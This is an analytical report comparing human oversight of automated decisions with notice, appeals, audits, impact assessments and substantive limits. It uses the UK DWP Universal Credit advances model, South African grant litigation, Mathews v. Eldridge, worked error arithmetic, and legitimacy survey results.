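# Human-in-the-loop oversight compared with notice, appeals, audits and substantive limits on automated decisions

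## What the safeguards are and what it means to rank them

Governments and companies use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or parole. Sometimes the system decides alone, but more often it produces a score or recommendation that largely settles the matter, and a member of staff does the rest. Both count as automated decisions. Because the systems make mistakes, and can make more about some groups than others, lawmakers and organisations have introduced protections. Most are procedural safeguards, which are rules about how someone makes, checks or challenges a decision. Others are substantive limits, which are rules about what an organisation may decide, which inputs it may use or what results it may produce, whatever the procedure.

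Human-in-the-loop oversight, or human oversight for short, is the best known procedural safeguard. A person examines the system's output before it takes effect and can change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, with examples from European and Indian law. Its popularity doesn't show that it protects people better than the alternatives, which are hard to compare with it because they act at different moments and on different things.

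### One refusal, followed through

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests, and has published a description of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP built the model from the outcomes of past requests, and the model outputs a probability of fraud for each new one. Suppose the model flags a request and the claimant gets no advance.

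Notice means telling the affected person that the organisation used a computer system. This claimant has had it only in a general form. DWP's own review of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), says the department's privacy policy tells claimants that it may use their data to detect fraud and that artificial intelligence is one of the methods. Neither document mentions telling the individual whose request the model picked out. Notice does not change a decision by itself, but a person who does not know that a system played a part has little reason to question it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about people appealing benefit decisions in North Carolina.

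The model cannot refuse the advance. It passes the flagged request to a DWP employee, who provides the human oversight by reviewing the available information and approving or declining the request. The employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that the referral came from the model, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. The department presents these measures as a protection against human bias. They should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information shows it to be wrong, though an employee may still suspect that a request was referred for a reason.

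DWP writes that there is "always a human intervention and decision". That is true of flagged requests but cannot be true of all requests, since in the same document DWP compares payment times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically". A person therefore makes every refusal that begins with the model, while some approvals are automatic, which is the right arrangement for claimants.

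Once the employee has declined, the claimant can appeal. An appeal is a reconsideration of a decision at the request of the person affected. DWP offers no separate route for cases involving the model. It holds that a human made the decision, so the claimant can appeal "as standard". The claimant can also ask again.

An audit examines how a system treats many cases rather than a single claimant's. Someone outside the team that runs the system usually carries it out. The DWP fairness assessment used a similar method but was not independent. For the year to March 2025, it compared how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often employees then rejected the flagged ones. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees rejected flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate, so a larger share of non-UK nationals had a request held up and then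 approved. No single case file could show this difference. DWP kept the model running and committed to retraining it.

The assessment has its own gaps. DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee turns the request down, so it counts a wrongful refusal as a success for the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

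An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out a system's likely harms and its measures against them. Ideally the organisation writes it before the system goes live, when the design is still easy to change. DWP's description of the tool refers to the same fairness assessment under the heading "Impact assessments", though that assessment came out after the model had scored at least a year's worth of requests. In practice, one document can serve as both a forecast of harm and a check on what happened.

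All of this leaves DWP free to score requests using any data it may lawfully hold. A substantive limit would narrow that freedom. For example, Parliament could forbid the department to use nationality, or any proxy for it, as an input to the model. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a ban would change any decision, because DWP describes the inputs only as claim characteristics. One modest limit on results already exists, since refusing an advance does not automatically mean refusing the Universal Credit claim itself.

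A South African court went much further. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people without income, and the social security agency tested applicants through automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Regulations issued in 2022 in many cases treated the system's result as definitive, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The ruling removes an input to the decision, whereas a reviewer or an appeal would have added a further step after it. The ruling may not be final, because the state took its case to the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, as allAfrica (2026)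 reported.

The table compares the usual forms of the six safeguards. In practice, the distinctions between them are less clear, as in DWP's arrangements.

| Safeguard | When it acts | One case or the whole system | Who sets it in motion | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the decision, or together with it | One case, or all applicants at once | The organisation | Nothing directly; it lets the person know that there is something to question |
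| Human oversight | During the decision, after the output and before it takes effect | One case at a time, for every case routed to a reviewer | The organisation, as a matter of routine | The decision in that case, before it does harm |
| Appeal | After the decision | One case | The person affected | The decision in that case, after it has taken effect |
| Audit | After many decisions, sometimes on test cases before launch | The whole system | The organisation, a regulator or a legal duty | Future decisions, if someone acts on the findings |
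| Impact assessment | Before launch, with later updates | The whole system | The organisation, often under a legal duty | The design, or the choice to use the system at all |
| Substantive limit | Before any decision | The whole system | A legislature, a regulator or a court | Which inputs, uses or results are open to the organisation |

The column on who sets a safeguard in motion deserves more attention than it usually gets. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke, and they show that the first can exist without the second. North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems directs state agencies to notify people whom those systems may affect, but it disclaims any enforceable right against the state, so a resident who receives no notice cannot use the framework to demand it. The state's 2026 AI plan also recommends that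 a human make the final decision on benefit claims. Gaikwad and colleagues note that this keeps an official responsible but gives the claimant no new way to complain.

### A reviewer in the loop and an appeal heard by a person

Human oversight and appeal are easy to confuse because in both, a person reads a file and may overrule the result. They differ in which files the person reads and when.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions a human reviewer can hold. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process reaches a decision by itself but the person can stop or alter it. A system that waits for approval has a person in the loop, while one that allows a few minutes for a veto and then proceeds has a person on the loop. The paper reserves the term "human oversight" for the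 second position, and only where the person is really able to intervene. This report uses the term for both positions, provided the person can act before the output takes effect. Someone who reads the logs at the end of the week can only shape later decisions, so their role is closer to an auditor's.

A DWP employee reviewing a flagged request is a gate. An appeal body is neither a gate nor a switch in this sense, because it acts only after the decision has taken effect and someone appeals.

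Human oversight covers every case routed through it, including those of people who would never have complained, while an appeal process covers only the cases people bring. People who don't appeal may still have received a wrong decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives two reasons they may stay silent, ignorance of the procedure and fear of disadvantage, and warns against judging an appeal process by the number of cases it receives. Access can also be a barrier. Appeals for South Africa's grant could be made only online, which made them hard to reach for applicants without internet access.

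Appeals can bring in information that the reviewer in the loop lacks. The reviewer generally works from the same file as the system, or something close to it. The person appealing may know that a bank deposit was a loan from a cousin, or that the database lists a job that ended last year. This only helps if the appeal body considers the new facts, because running the same check against the same outdated records will produce the same refusal. According to a law firm's summary, Fasken's *Breaking barriers High Court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), the South African court found that the grant's appeals process repeated the problems of the original decision, and it required that refused applicants be free to submit new evidence.

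An organisation can have both safeguards, as DWP does, but having one can weaken the case for the other. DWP has no separate appeal process for the model because a human makes each decision. Little is lost if the human check is good. But if employees mostly accept the model's flags without much scrutiny, claimants have to use an ordinary appeal to challenge what was in substance the model's decision, quite possibly without knowing that a model was involved.

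### What a ranking could rest on

Ranking safeguards requires a criterion. The obvious one is how many wrong decisions remain after the safeguard is used, including any new errors reviewers introduce. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires some evidence of the right answer that is independent of the reviewers. DWP's figures do not include such evidence.

Unequal treatment of groups needs to be measured separately from the total number of errors. If a safeguard halved the number of wrongful refusals but all the remaining ones fell on a single group, the total would show only an improvement.

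Two more yardsticks are perceived legitimacy and the person's chance to be heard. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision as proper, whether or not it is correct. People may accept a bad decision if the procedure was reassuring. The chance to be heard means being able to give one's own account to somebody with the power to act on it. Many people value this even when it does not change the result.

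Ranking safeguards also means comparing their cost and delay, which affect claimants as well as the organisation. Before DWP had the model, it required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. This was about as thorough as human checking gets, but it slowed everyone down. Now, flagged requests that employees go on to approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. A day is short, but it matters to someone who asked for an advance because they had run out of money. Other reviews are more intrusive. DWP is testing a second model, which selects existing claims for staff to review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21 per cent of such reviews identified a payment error.

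The same two safeguards can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these yardsticks is used. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of invented hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. Having a human decide based on the AI's suggestions, rather than leaving the decision to the AI alone, raised the probability that they chose a system by about 29 percentage points. A human re-review after rejection, which is an appeal, raised it by about 16. The human decision-maker therefore ranks higher on applicants' stated preferences, which are closely related to perceived legitimacy. But the appeal ranks higher on the chance to be heard, because a rejected applicant can invoke it, whereas Wang and colleagues point out that a nominal human in the loop gives the applicant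 nothing to invoke.

Ranking human oversight against appeals, audits, impact assessments and substantive limits therefore involves several questions, most of them open. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), the best-known survey in favour of human oversight, found that oversight raised the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic government decisions more than notice did. The paper cautions that it compared oversight only with notice and with no safeguard, and that its results do not cover other procedural or substantive safeguards.

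The job-seeker experiment narrows the gap, since it tests human involvement, appeal and an independent bias audit in one design, with the audit well behind at about 7 points. But it records choices between hypothetical employers, presents every safeguard as free of cost, and gives no information on how well any of them works. Job seekers' preferences can't show how many wrongful rejections each safeguard would have reversed.

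## What each safeguard can correct in theory

Estimating how many wrong decisions a safeguard would correct requires evidence about reviewers and appeals, but we can also infer a good deal from how the safeguards work. American lawyers were arguing about this decades before agencies used machine learning, starting with a dispute over a disability benefit.

### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In 1972 a state agency reviewed whether a man named Eldridge, who had received federal disability benefits since 1968, was still unable to work. It sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter why it believed his disability had ended. He disputed its account of his back condition, but the agency stopped the benefits anyway. He could have asked it to reconsider and later had a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official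 who decides cases within the benefits administration. Instead he sued, claiming a constitutional right to a hearing before the payments stopped. Welfare recipients had won that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970.

Eldridge lost. The opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), gives judges three factors to weigh when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

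1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive the person of that interest, and the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra procedure would take.

Under the second factor, a safeguard's value depends on what protections the person already has. Eldridge already had notice, reasons, a summary of the evidence and the chance to reply in writing, so the Court only had to estimate what an earlier hearing would add. It thought the hearing would add little, because disability decisions rest mostly on medical reports, which officials can assess well on paper. A hearing was worth more in welfare cases, where decisions more often depended on whether officials believed a witness.

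The Court also considered the whole caseload, holding that procedural rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. As a share of all denials of benefits, however, reversals came to 12.2 per cent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, which typically took two months, and without them the rate was 3.3 per cent. The Court did not regard any of these figures as decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then on file.

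Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the Court had focused on technique and neglected value. Judges cannot weigh a private interest until they have decided what due process is meant to protect. In *Mathews*, for example, the majority rated Eldridge's interest below a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and a worker who loses them may have private resources or qualify for other government help. Justice Brennan answered in dissent that, after the benefits stopped, Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

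### Hearings for individuals and quality control for everyone

A hearing helps the person who asks for one. Benefit agencies can also sample their own decisions, look for mistakes and correct the staff or rules that produced them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended this kind of checking in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) and suggested that it might count as the "management side" of due process. Mashaw used the same phrase in the title of a 1974 article.

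Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, expected quality control to achieve much more in the decisions made before a hearing than at the hearing itself. He reasoned that some errors are more harmful than others. Refusing a severely disabled person does far more damage than refusing someone so close to the legal line that either answer would be defensible. He also observed that administrative law judges hear relatively few cases, and he took most of those to be close ones. If so, many of the more harmful errors lie among the earlier decisions, which every claimant goes through and many never challenge. Unlike a hearing, quality control can protect claimants who never complain.

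He also used invented figures to compare checking decisions before they take effect with checking them afterwards. An office decides 100,000 cases a year, and an erroneous award runs for 60 months. Checking decisions afterwards lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point, while checking a 5 per cent sample beforehand lowers it by 2 points. The earlier check therefore avoids a further 1,000 errors, or 60,000 months of wrong payments. Holding up the sampled cases for three months each adds 15,000 months of delay, so the earlier check is much better on these figures. But the example assumes that reading 5,000 files prevents 2,000 errors. Unless at least two in five of the sampled decisions were wrong, some of that gain must come from adjudicators learning from their corrected cases.

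Mashaw himself raised the most serious objection, which is that whoever runs the checks chooses which errors to look for. If the reviewers concentrate on awards, adjudicators learn that only wrongful grants will get them into trouble, so they refuse more claims. He cited regional reviews in one benefit programme that found 20 per cent more errors in denials than in awards, so checking only awards would have missed the larger problem. In 1974 he had expected judges to police this, but by 1980 he was less confident and favoured an independent body to monitor the agencies.

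Some lawyers may doubt that quality control is a form of fair procedure. William Simon's *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* describes the idea of fairness in *Goldberg* as centred on claims that individuals bring for themselves, in a process separate from ordinary administration. On that understanding, quality control provides no fair procedure to a claimant whose case is not in the sample.

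Automation strengthens the case for looking at the whole system. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the substance of legal rules when they translate them into code, often without meaning to. The changed rule then applies to everyone. Hearings are poorly suited to finding it because uninformative notices discourage people from requesting one, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. The benefit systems in Colorado and Texas also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, leaving hearing officers little to examine.

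An expert witness could explain what the software had done, but Citron expects courts applying *Mathews* to refuse one as too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analysis costs $200,000 and each corrected decision is worth $2,000. The analysis costs far more than a single claimant's correction is worth, but if the same fault has affected 500 people, the corrections are worth $1 million, five times the cost of the analysis. Citron proposes partly replacing adversarial hearings with inquisitorial quality control, in which officials search for faults themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one. She would also make the rules inside the software more open to scrutiny.

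Her criticism of the *Mathews* test may go too far. In 1976 the Court considered the cost of hearings across the whole programme, so a judge could count the benefits in the same way. But the judge sees only one claimant, and perhaps nobody yet knows about the other 499. Her remedy faces a harder problem with models that learned from past outcomes. Officials can compare a coded eligibility rule with the statute, but a learned model has no written rule to compare, so they have to judge it by its results, which requires independent evidence of which decisions were right.

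### A human decision or a right to contest

Many governments have endorsed a more direct protection, in which people review important algorithmic decisions and have the final say. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each person, and harmful effects on others. He limits the argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to make useful predictions, such as welfare, bail and sentencing. He also points out that human and machine decisions are hard to separate, so the real dispute is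 about when people become involved.

His example on accuracy is Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to locate defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave up the tool under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Locating pipes differs from deciding benefit claims, but the example shows that people can prefer human judgement even when it is less accurate.

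Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision. Statisticians call a risk score well calibrated when its predictions match what happens. For example, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk should have the predicted outcome. Huq's right must be broader than this, since he offers it as an answer to problems of due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes it as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

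Calibration describes a tool's performance across a group, so a well-calibrated tool can still be wrong about one person. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a well-calibrated tool would let Taylor challenge the tool's overall record, but she needed someone to look at her file.

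Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would give people in her position an individual right to challenge the decision, modelled on due process and adapted to AI. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on governing whole systems in advance, and they want this right in addition. It demands less than a human decision in every case, because the machine can still make the first decision. The right would be useful even if audits work well, as long as the affected person is best placed to point out some errors.

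A right to human review can add errors if the people who use it mostly received correct decisions. An essay in Psyche, which argues in Huq's terms, imagines an automated grading system where wealthy parents lodge most of the objections, on behalf of children who deserved their low marks. If the reviewers give in, they replace correct marks with wrong ones.

The people with good cases may also be unable to prove them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

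- The person does not know why the organisation refused them.
- They have an explanation but no evidence with which to test it.
- They have evidence but no forum that will hear the challenge.
- The forum has no clear standard for deciding.
- They win, and nobody corrects the decision.

In a set of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, Stewart counted one success in 11 resolved cases where the challengers had no access to evidence about the system, and 101 in 109 where they had at least some. The gap is too large to take at face value, because people with strong evidence are more likely to sue and a single researcher coded all the cases. In borderline cases, he recorded "partial access" if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to sorting cases by their strength. The failures still show how much else has to be in place before a right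 to contest corrects anything. Stewart proposes letting affected people rerun the system with altered inputs to see whether the result changes. This would not require disclosing how the model works.

### An invented example with 10,000 decisions

A simple calculation with invented figures helps show what these arguments depend on. A system makes 10,000 decisions, of which E = 1,000 are wrong refusals and C = 9,000 are correct.

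Start with human oversight of every case. Reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, but they also spoil a share *w* of the correct decisions. The number of errors left is

E(1 − d) + Cw.

If *d* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.03, reviewers correct 400 wrong refusals but create 270 new errors, which leaves 870 errors. Even a low rate of overturning correct decisions adds many errors, because most of the original decisions are correct.

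For appeals, let *t* be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal (the take-up rate) and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. The errors left are

E(1 − ts).

With take-up (*t*) at 0.1 and the success rate (*s*) at 0.8, appeals correct 80 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals and leave 920. Oversight corrects more, even though the appeal body is twice as good at recognising an error, because only 100 of the 1,000 reach appeal. Appeals correct as many errors as oversight when *ts* is 0.13, which at the same success rate means a take-up of 16.25 per cent, and they correct more when *ts* is higher.

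The result also depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose its developers halve the errors to 500 and the reviewers perform as before. The reviewers now correct 200 errors but change 285 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 585 errors instead of the 500 there would be without oversight. With these reviewers, oversight adds more errors than it removes whenever the system is wrong in fewer than about 7 per cent of cases. This gives some support to Huq, but it depends entirely on *d* and *w*, which can be measured only by studying real reviewers.

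The appeals formula overstates the gain from appeals because it ignores people who were correctly refused. Suppose 3,000 of the correct decisions are refusals, a tenth of those people appeal, and a fifth of their appeals wrongly succeed. That adds 60 errors and reduces the net gain from 80 to 20. If people with weak cases appealed more often than people with strong ones, as in the Psyche example, the gain could disappear.

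An audit works on later decisions. Suppose that a single fault causes half the errors, that the audit has a probability *p* = 0.6 of finding it, and that the organisation then has a probability *r* = 0.8 of mending it. The expected number of errors in the next batch of 10,000 is

E(1 − 0.5pr) = 760.

This figure is an average of two outcomes. There is a 48 per cent chance that the fault is fixed and 500 errors remain, and a 52 per cent chance that nothing changes. The audit does not help the 1,000 people already wrongly refused unless the organisation reopens their cases. If the audit follows the first batch and any repair lasts, oversight still has slightly fewer expected errors after two batches, but after three the expected total is 2,520 with the audit and 2,610 with oversight of every batch.

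An impact assessment can follow the same formula, except that it comes early enough to reduce errors in the first batch. It will probably reveal less, because there are no real decisions to examine yet. If *p* is only 0.3, the first batch has an expected 880 errors.

A complete ban on using the system removes all 1,000 of its errors but adds those of whatever replaces it, so the effect depends on the replacement. If staff deciding alone would make 700 errors in the same cases, the ban prevents a net 300 errors. If they would make 1,200, it adds 200.

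Notice corrects no errors on its own, but where people can appeal, it may lead more of them to do so. If take-up rises from 10 to 30 per cent, successful appeals rise from 80 to 240. The 160 extra corrections alone exceed the net 130 that oversight achieved. If only 40 per cent of appeals succeed, because people cannot get the evidence they need, the same rise in take-up adds 80 corrections.

| Safeguard | Errors left per 10,000 decisions | Batch affected |
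|---|---:|---|
| None, or notice alone | 1,000 | Current |
| Human oversight | 870 | Current |
| Appeal, 10% take-up | 920 | Current |
| Notice and appeal, 30% take-up | 760 | Current |
| Audit | 760 expected | Next |
| Impact assessment | 880 expected | First |
| Ban on the use | Whatever the replacement produces | All later batches |

Notice and appeals are complements, because each is worth more when the other is present. Oversight and appeals partly replace each other. After reviewers have caught 400 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, an appeal process with 10 per cent take-up corrects 48 of the remaining 600, compared with 80 if there were no reviewers. This assumes that the reviewers' new errors are wrongful grants, which nobody appeals. The second *Mathews* factor points to this kind of calculation. Notice and appeals cannot usefully be valued in isolation, and comparing oversight with notice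 alone puts notice in its weakest position.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas give every error the same weight. Mashaw would not accept this, since 80 corrections for severely disabled people may be worth more than 130 for people on the borderline. It also matters who bears the reviewers' 270 new errors. Someone the system rightly approved but a reviewer then refused would have been better off without the safeguard.

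The cost of review also affects the comparison. Oversight requires someone to read 10,000 files for a net gain of 130, or one for every 77 files. In the less favourable version of the appeals example, the appeal body reads 400 files for a net gain of 20, or one for every 20 files. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that money spent on procedure may come from deserving claimants, because welfare programmes have limited resources.

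The formula counts a successful appeal as a complete correction, however late the appeal succeeds. In Eldridge's programme, more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing. Claimants who won received back pay, but that alone would not have returned Eldridge's house. Oversight takes place before the loss, but it causes some delay for everyone it covers.

Safeguards can also change how many errors people make in the first place. Staff who expect a successful appeal may take more care with refusals, which would reduce E. Quality control can increase E if staff learn from it to refuse whenever they are in doubt. The model holds E fixed, so it leaves out both effects.

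Finally, people may be owed a procedure for reasons that have little to do with the number of errors. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accurate systems can still lack legitimacy, because the public also wants to know what gives someone the right to decide, what the reasons are and what chance there is of an impartial review. That claim is about what people accept, while *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) makes the moral claim that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. Someone who holds that moral view could think Eldridge was owed a hearing even if hearings never changed a result.

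## Two legitimacy surveys and the limits of comparing with notice

Waldman and Martin ran two surveys in the United States that described decisions to people and asked whether they accepted them. One covered decisions by government and the other decisions by companies. In the government survey, mentioned earlier, human oversight did better than notice. In the company survey, oversight did no better than notice, and in one version did clearly worse, while appeals did better than both. These conflicting results show how little a comparison with notice can establish about the other safeguards.

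### The government survey

In a vignette survey, respondents rate short invented cases whose features a computer varies at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the ratings. For the government survey, 294 people rated 30 vignettes each, giving 8,820 ratings in all. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and Waldman and Martin do not claim that they represent the American public.

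In every vignette a computer program made one of five decisions: which potholes to fix, how to divide school funds, which neighbourhoods the police patrol, which services a patient receives under the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, or who leaves prison early. The vignette gave the source of the data and the share of decisions a review had found to be wrong, which was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. In the last sentence, the organisation either hired a privacy professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a computer program made it, or did neither. In one example, the program estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the wrong prisoner stays in prison 40 per cent of the time, and the organisation notifies citizens that a program makes the decision.

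Respondents then used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" from -100 to +100, without seeing the numbers. The average rating was 8.94 with human oversight, -3.86 with notice and -26.39 with neither.

A separate group of 305 people rated the same decisions made by "a group of individuals" instead of a program, and gave them an average of -8.72. The vignettes about officials included no safeguard, which favours the program in the comparison, so these ratings do not show that people prefer a supervised program to human officials.

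Waldman and Martin also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others constant. Oversight gained 11.08 points over notice, but the gain varied a good deal by decision:

| Decision | Gain from oversight over notice |
|---|---:|
| Potholes | 2.34 (not statistically significant) |
| School funds | 8.68 |
| Health services | 12.72 |
| Police patrols | 16.77 |
| Parole | 18.98 |

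The researchers had predicted that oversight would add less as decisions became more important, but they found roughly the opposite. The pattern is not perfect, since people in an earlier test called health services far more critical to someone's life than police patrols. Only the health and parole vignettes concerned decisions about individuals, and oversight added more in both than it did overall.

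In the regression, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered a program's perceived legitimacy by 10.80 points, almost exactly as much as oversight raised it relative to notice. On these estimates, respondents would find a program with oversight and a 20 per cent error rate about as legitimate as one with notice and a 10 per cent error rate.

Waldman and Martin qualify the ranking by noting that their results "only compare human-in-the-loop governance to notice". They add that oversight was simply the most substantial of the three conditions they studied, and that policymakers should consider more than popular legitimacy. Their conclusion is less guarded and presents the study as evidence for arguments about "the need for robust human governance".

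The researchers say they left out the other safeguards because non-experts may not be familiar with them and simple options were more likely to give good results. This concern is reasonable for their examples, legal remedies and nondiscrimination, but less convincing for appeals, which they described in a few words in the company survey.

### The company survey

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, asked about decisions by companies and included appeals, audits and impact assessments. They used the same slider and again recruited through Mechanical Turk. This time the program decided which advertisements a person sees online, which songs an app suggests, whether a platform takes down someone's video, whom a company hires or which insurance claims it pays.

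They ran nine versions of the survey, with between 384 and 538 respondents in each, because they feared that a striking feature such as the use of race would overwhelm the rest. The simplest version gave only the type of decision. Others added the outcome for the person, such as whether the insurer paid the claim, or a factor the program had partly relied on: the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race and ethnicity. In one version, people made the decisions instead of a program.

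Four versions included a safeguard. The vignette told respondents that the individual had learned one of the following:

- the organisation notifies individuals that a computer program made the decision (notice);
- the organisation hired a professional to oversee the automated decision (human oversight);
- individuals can appeal automated decisions to a review board (appeal);
- an external firm conducts an independent audit every year to ensure that automated decisions are not biased (audit);
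- the organisation did an impact assessment on the automated system (impact assessment).

The cleanest comparison comes from the version that gave only the type of decision and the safeguard. Compared with notice, appeals raised ratings by 4.54 points, while audits lowered them by 3.01, human oversight by 6.49 and impact assessments by 6.58. Martin and Waldman had expected every safeguard to raise ratings, and more robust ones to raise them more, and they call the result a surprise.

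The next table compares that version with the other three. All figures are differences from notice, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| What else the vignette contained | Appeal | Audit | Human oversight | Impact assessment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | +4.54* | -3.01* | -6.49* | -6.58* |
| A factor the program used | +1.10 | +1.40 | -2.78 | -1.83 |
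| The outcome | +8.33* | +2.96* | -0.44 | -4.61* |
| The outcome and a factor | +1.65 | +2.15 | +0.28 | -2.02 |

The results vary more across the four versions than the first row suggests. Appeals clearly beat notice in two versions. Oversight was clearly worse than notice in one version and about level with it in two. Audits ranged from slightly worse than notice to slightly better. No result in the company survey favours oversight over notice. Appeals did best of the safeguards tested, but the size of their lead depends heavily on what else respondents know.

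Appeals increased perceived legitimacy mainly when the decision went against the person. For decisions with a bad outcome, the average legitimacy rating rose from -4.07 without any safeguard to 17.89 with an appeal. For decisions with a good outcome, it rose only from 33.23 to 35.83, as one would expect when the person has nothing to appeal against. Even with an appeal, respondents rated decisions with a bad outcome as less legitimate than those with a good one.

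Those gains are measured against vignettes that mentioned no safeguard, so some of the improvement might have come from notice. Averaged over good and bad outcomes, an appeal raised ratings by about 12.3 points compared with no safeguard, but by only 8.33 compared with notice. Notice alone would therefore have produced roughly a third of the gain.

### Joining the surveys through notice

Oversight could be compared with appeals indirectly, using each safeguard's advantage over notice. Oversight beat notice by 11.08 in the government survey, and appeals beat notice by 4.54 in the company survey, so oversight would be expected to beat appeals by 6.54. The company survey also allows a direct comparison, because the same version contained both safeguards. The table is arithmetic on the published estimates, not a finding of either paper.

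| Route | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through notice | 11.08 - 4.54 = 6.54 | Oversight 6.54 points above appeals |
| Direct, within the company survey | 4.54 - (-6.49) = 11.03 | Appeals 11.03 points above oversight |

The two routes give opposite rankings, and their results differ by 17.57 points. The figure for appeals is the same in both, so the whole discrepancy comes from oversight, which was 11.08 points better than notice in one survey and 6.49 points worse in the other. Both differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

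The indirect and direct routes still disagree when the appeal figures come from the other three versions of the company survey. The indirect route puts oversight ahead by 2.75 to 9.98 points, while the direct route puts appeals ahead by 1.37 to 8.77 points, though the smallest of the direct route's leads could easily be noise. The indirect result does change with the choice of government decision. If the comparison starts from potholes, where oversight gained only 2.34 points, the indirect route puts appeals ahead by 2.20 points. Starting from parole would lead to the opposite conclusion with the same appeal figure.

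Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody has tested two drugs against each other and they have to compare them using trials of each drug against a placebo. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, describes transitivity as the core assumption behind an indirect comparison. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, 2024) gives the usual statement of this assumption, which is that the trials must be similar in all respects apart from the treatments. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "incoherence" for disagreement between direct and indirect evidence on the same comparison.

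The two legitimacy surveys are far from meeting the condition, because one was about government and the other about companies. People may trust a government to appoint an overseer in good faith but suspect that a company's overseer works for the company. Before presenting their results, Martin and Waldman raised the possibility that people discount safeguards that seem to come from corporate self-interest.

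The surveys also asked about very different decisions, such as parole and benefits in the government survey and playlists in the company survey. Within the government survey alone, oversight's gain ranged from 2 to 19 points depending on the decision, so this difference might explain much of the reversal. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because oversight did not produce a loss even for decisions about potholes.

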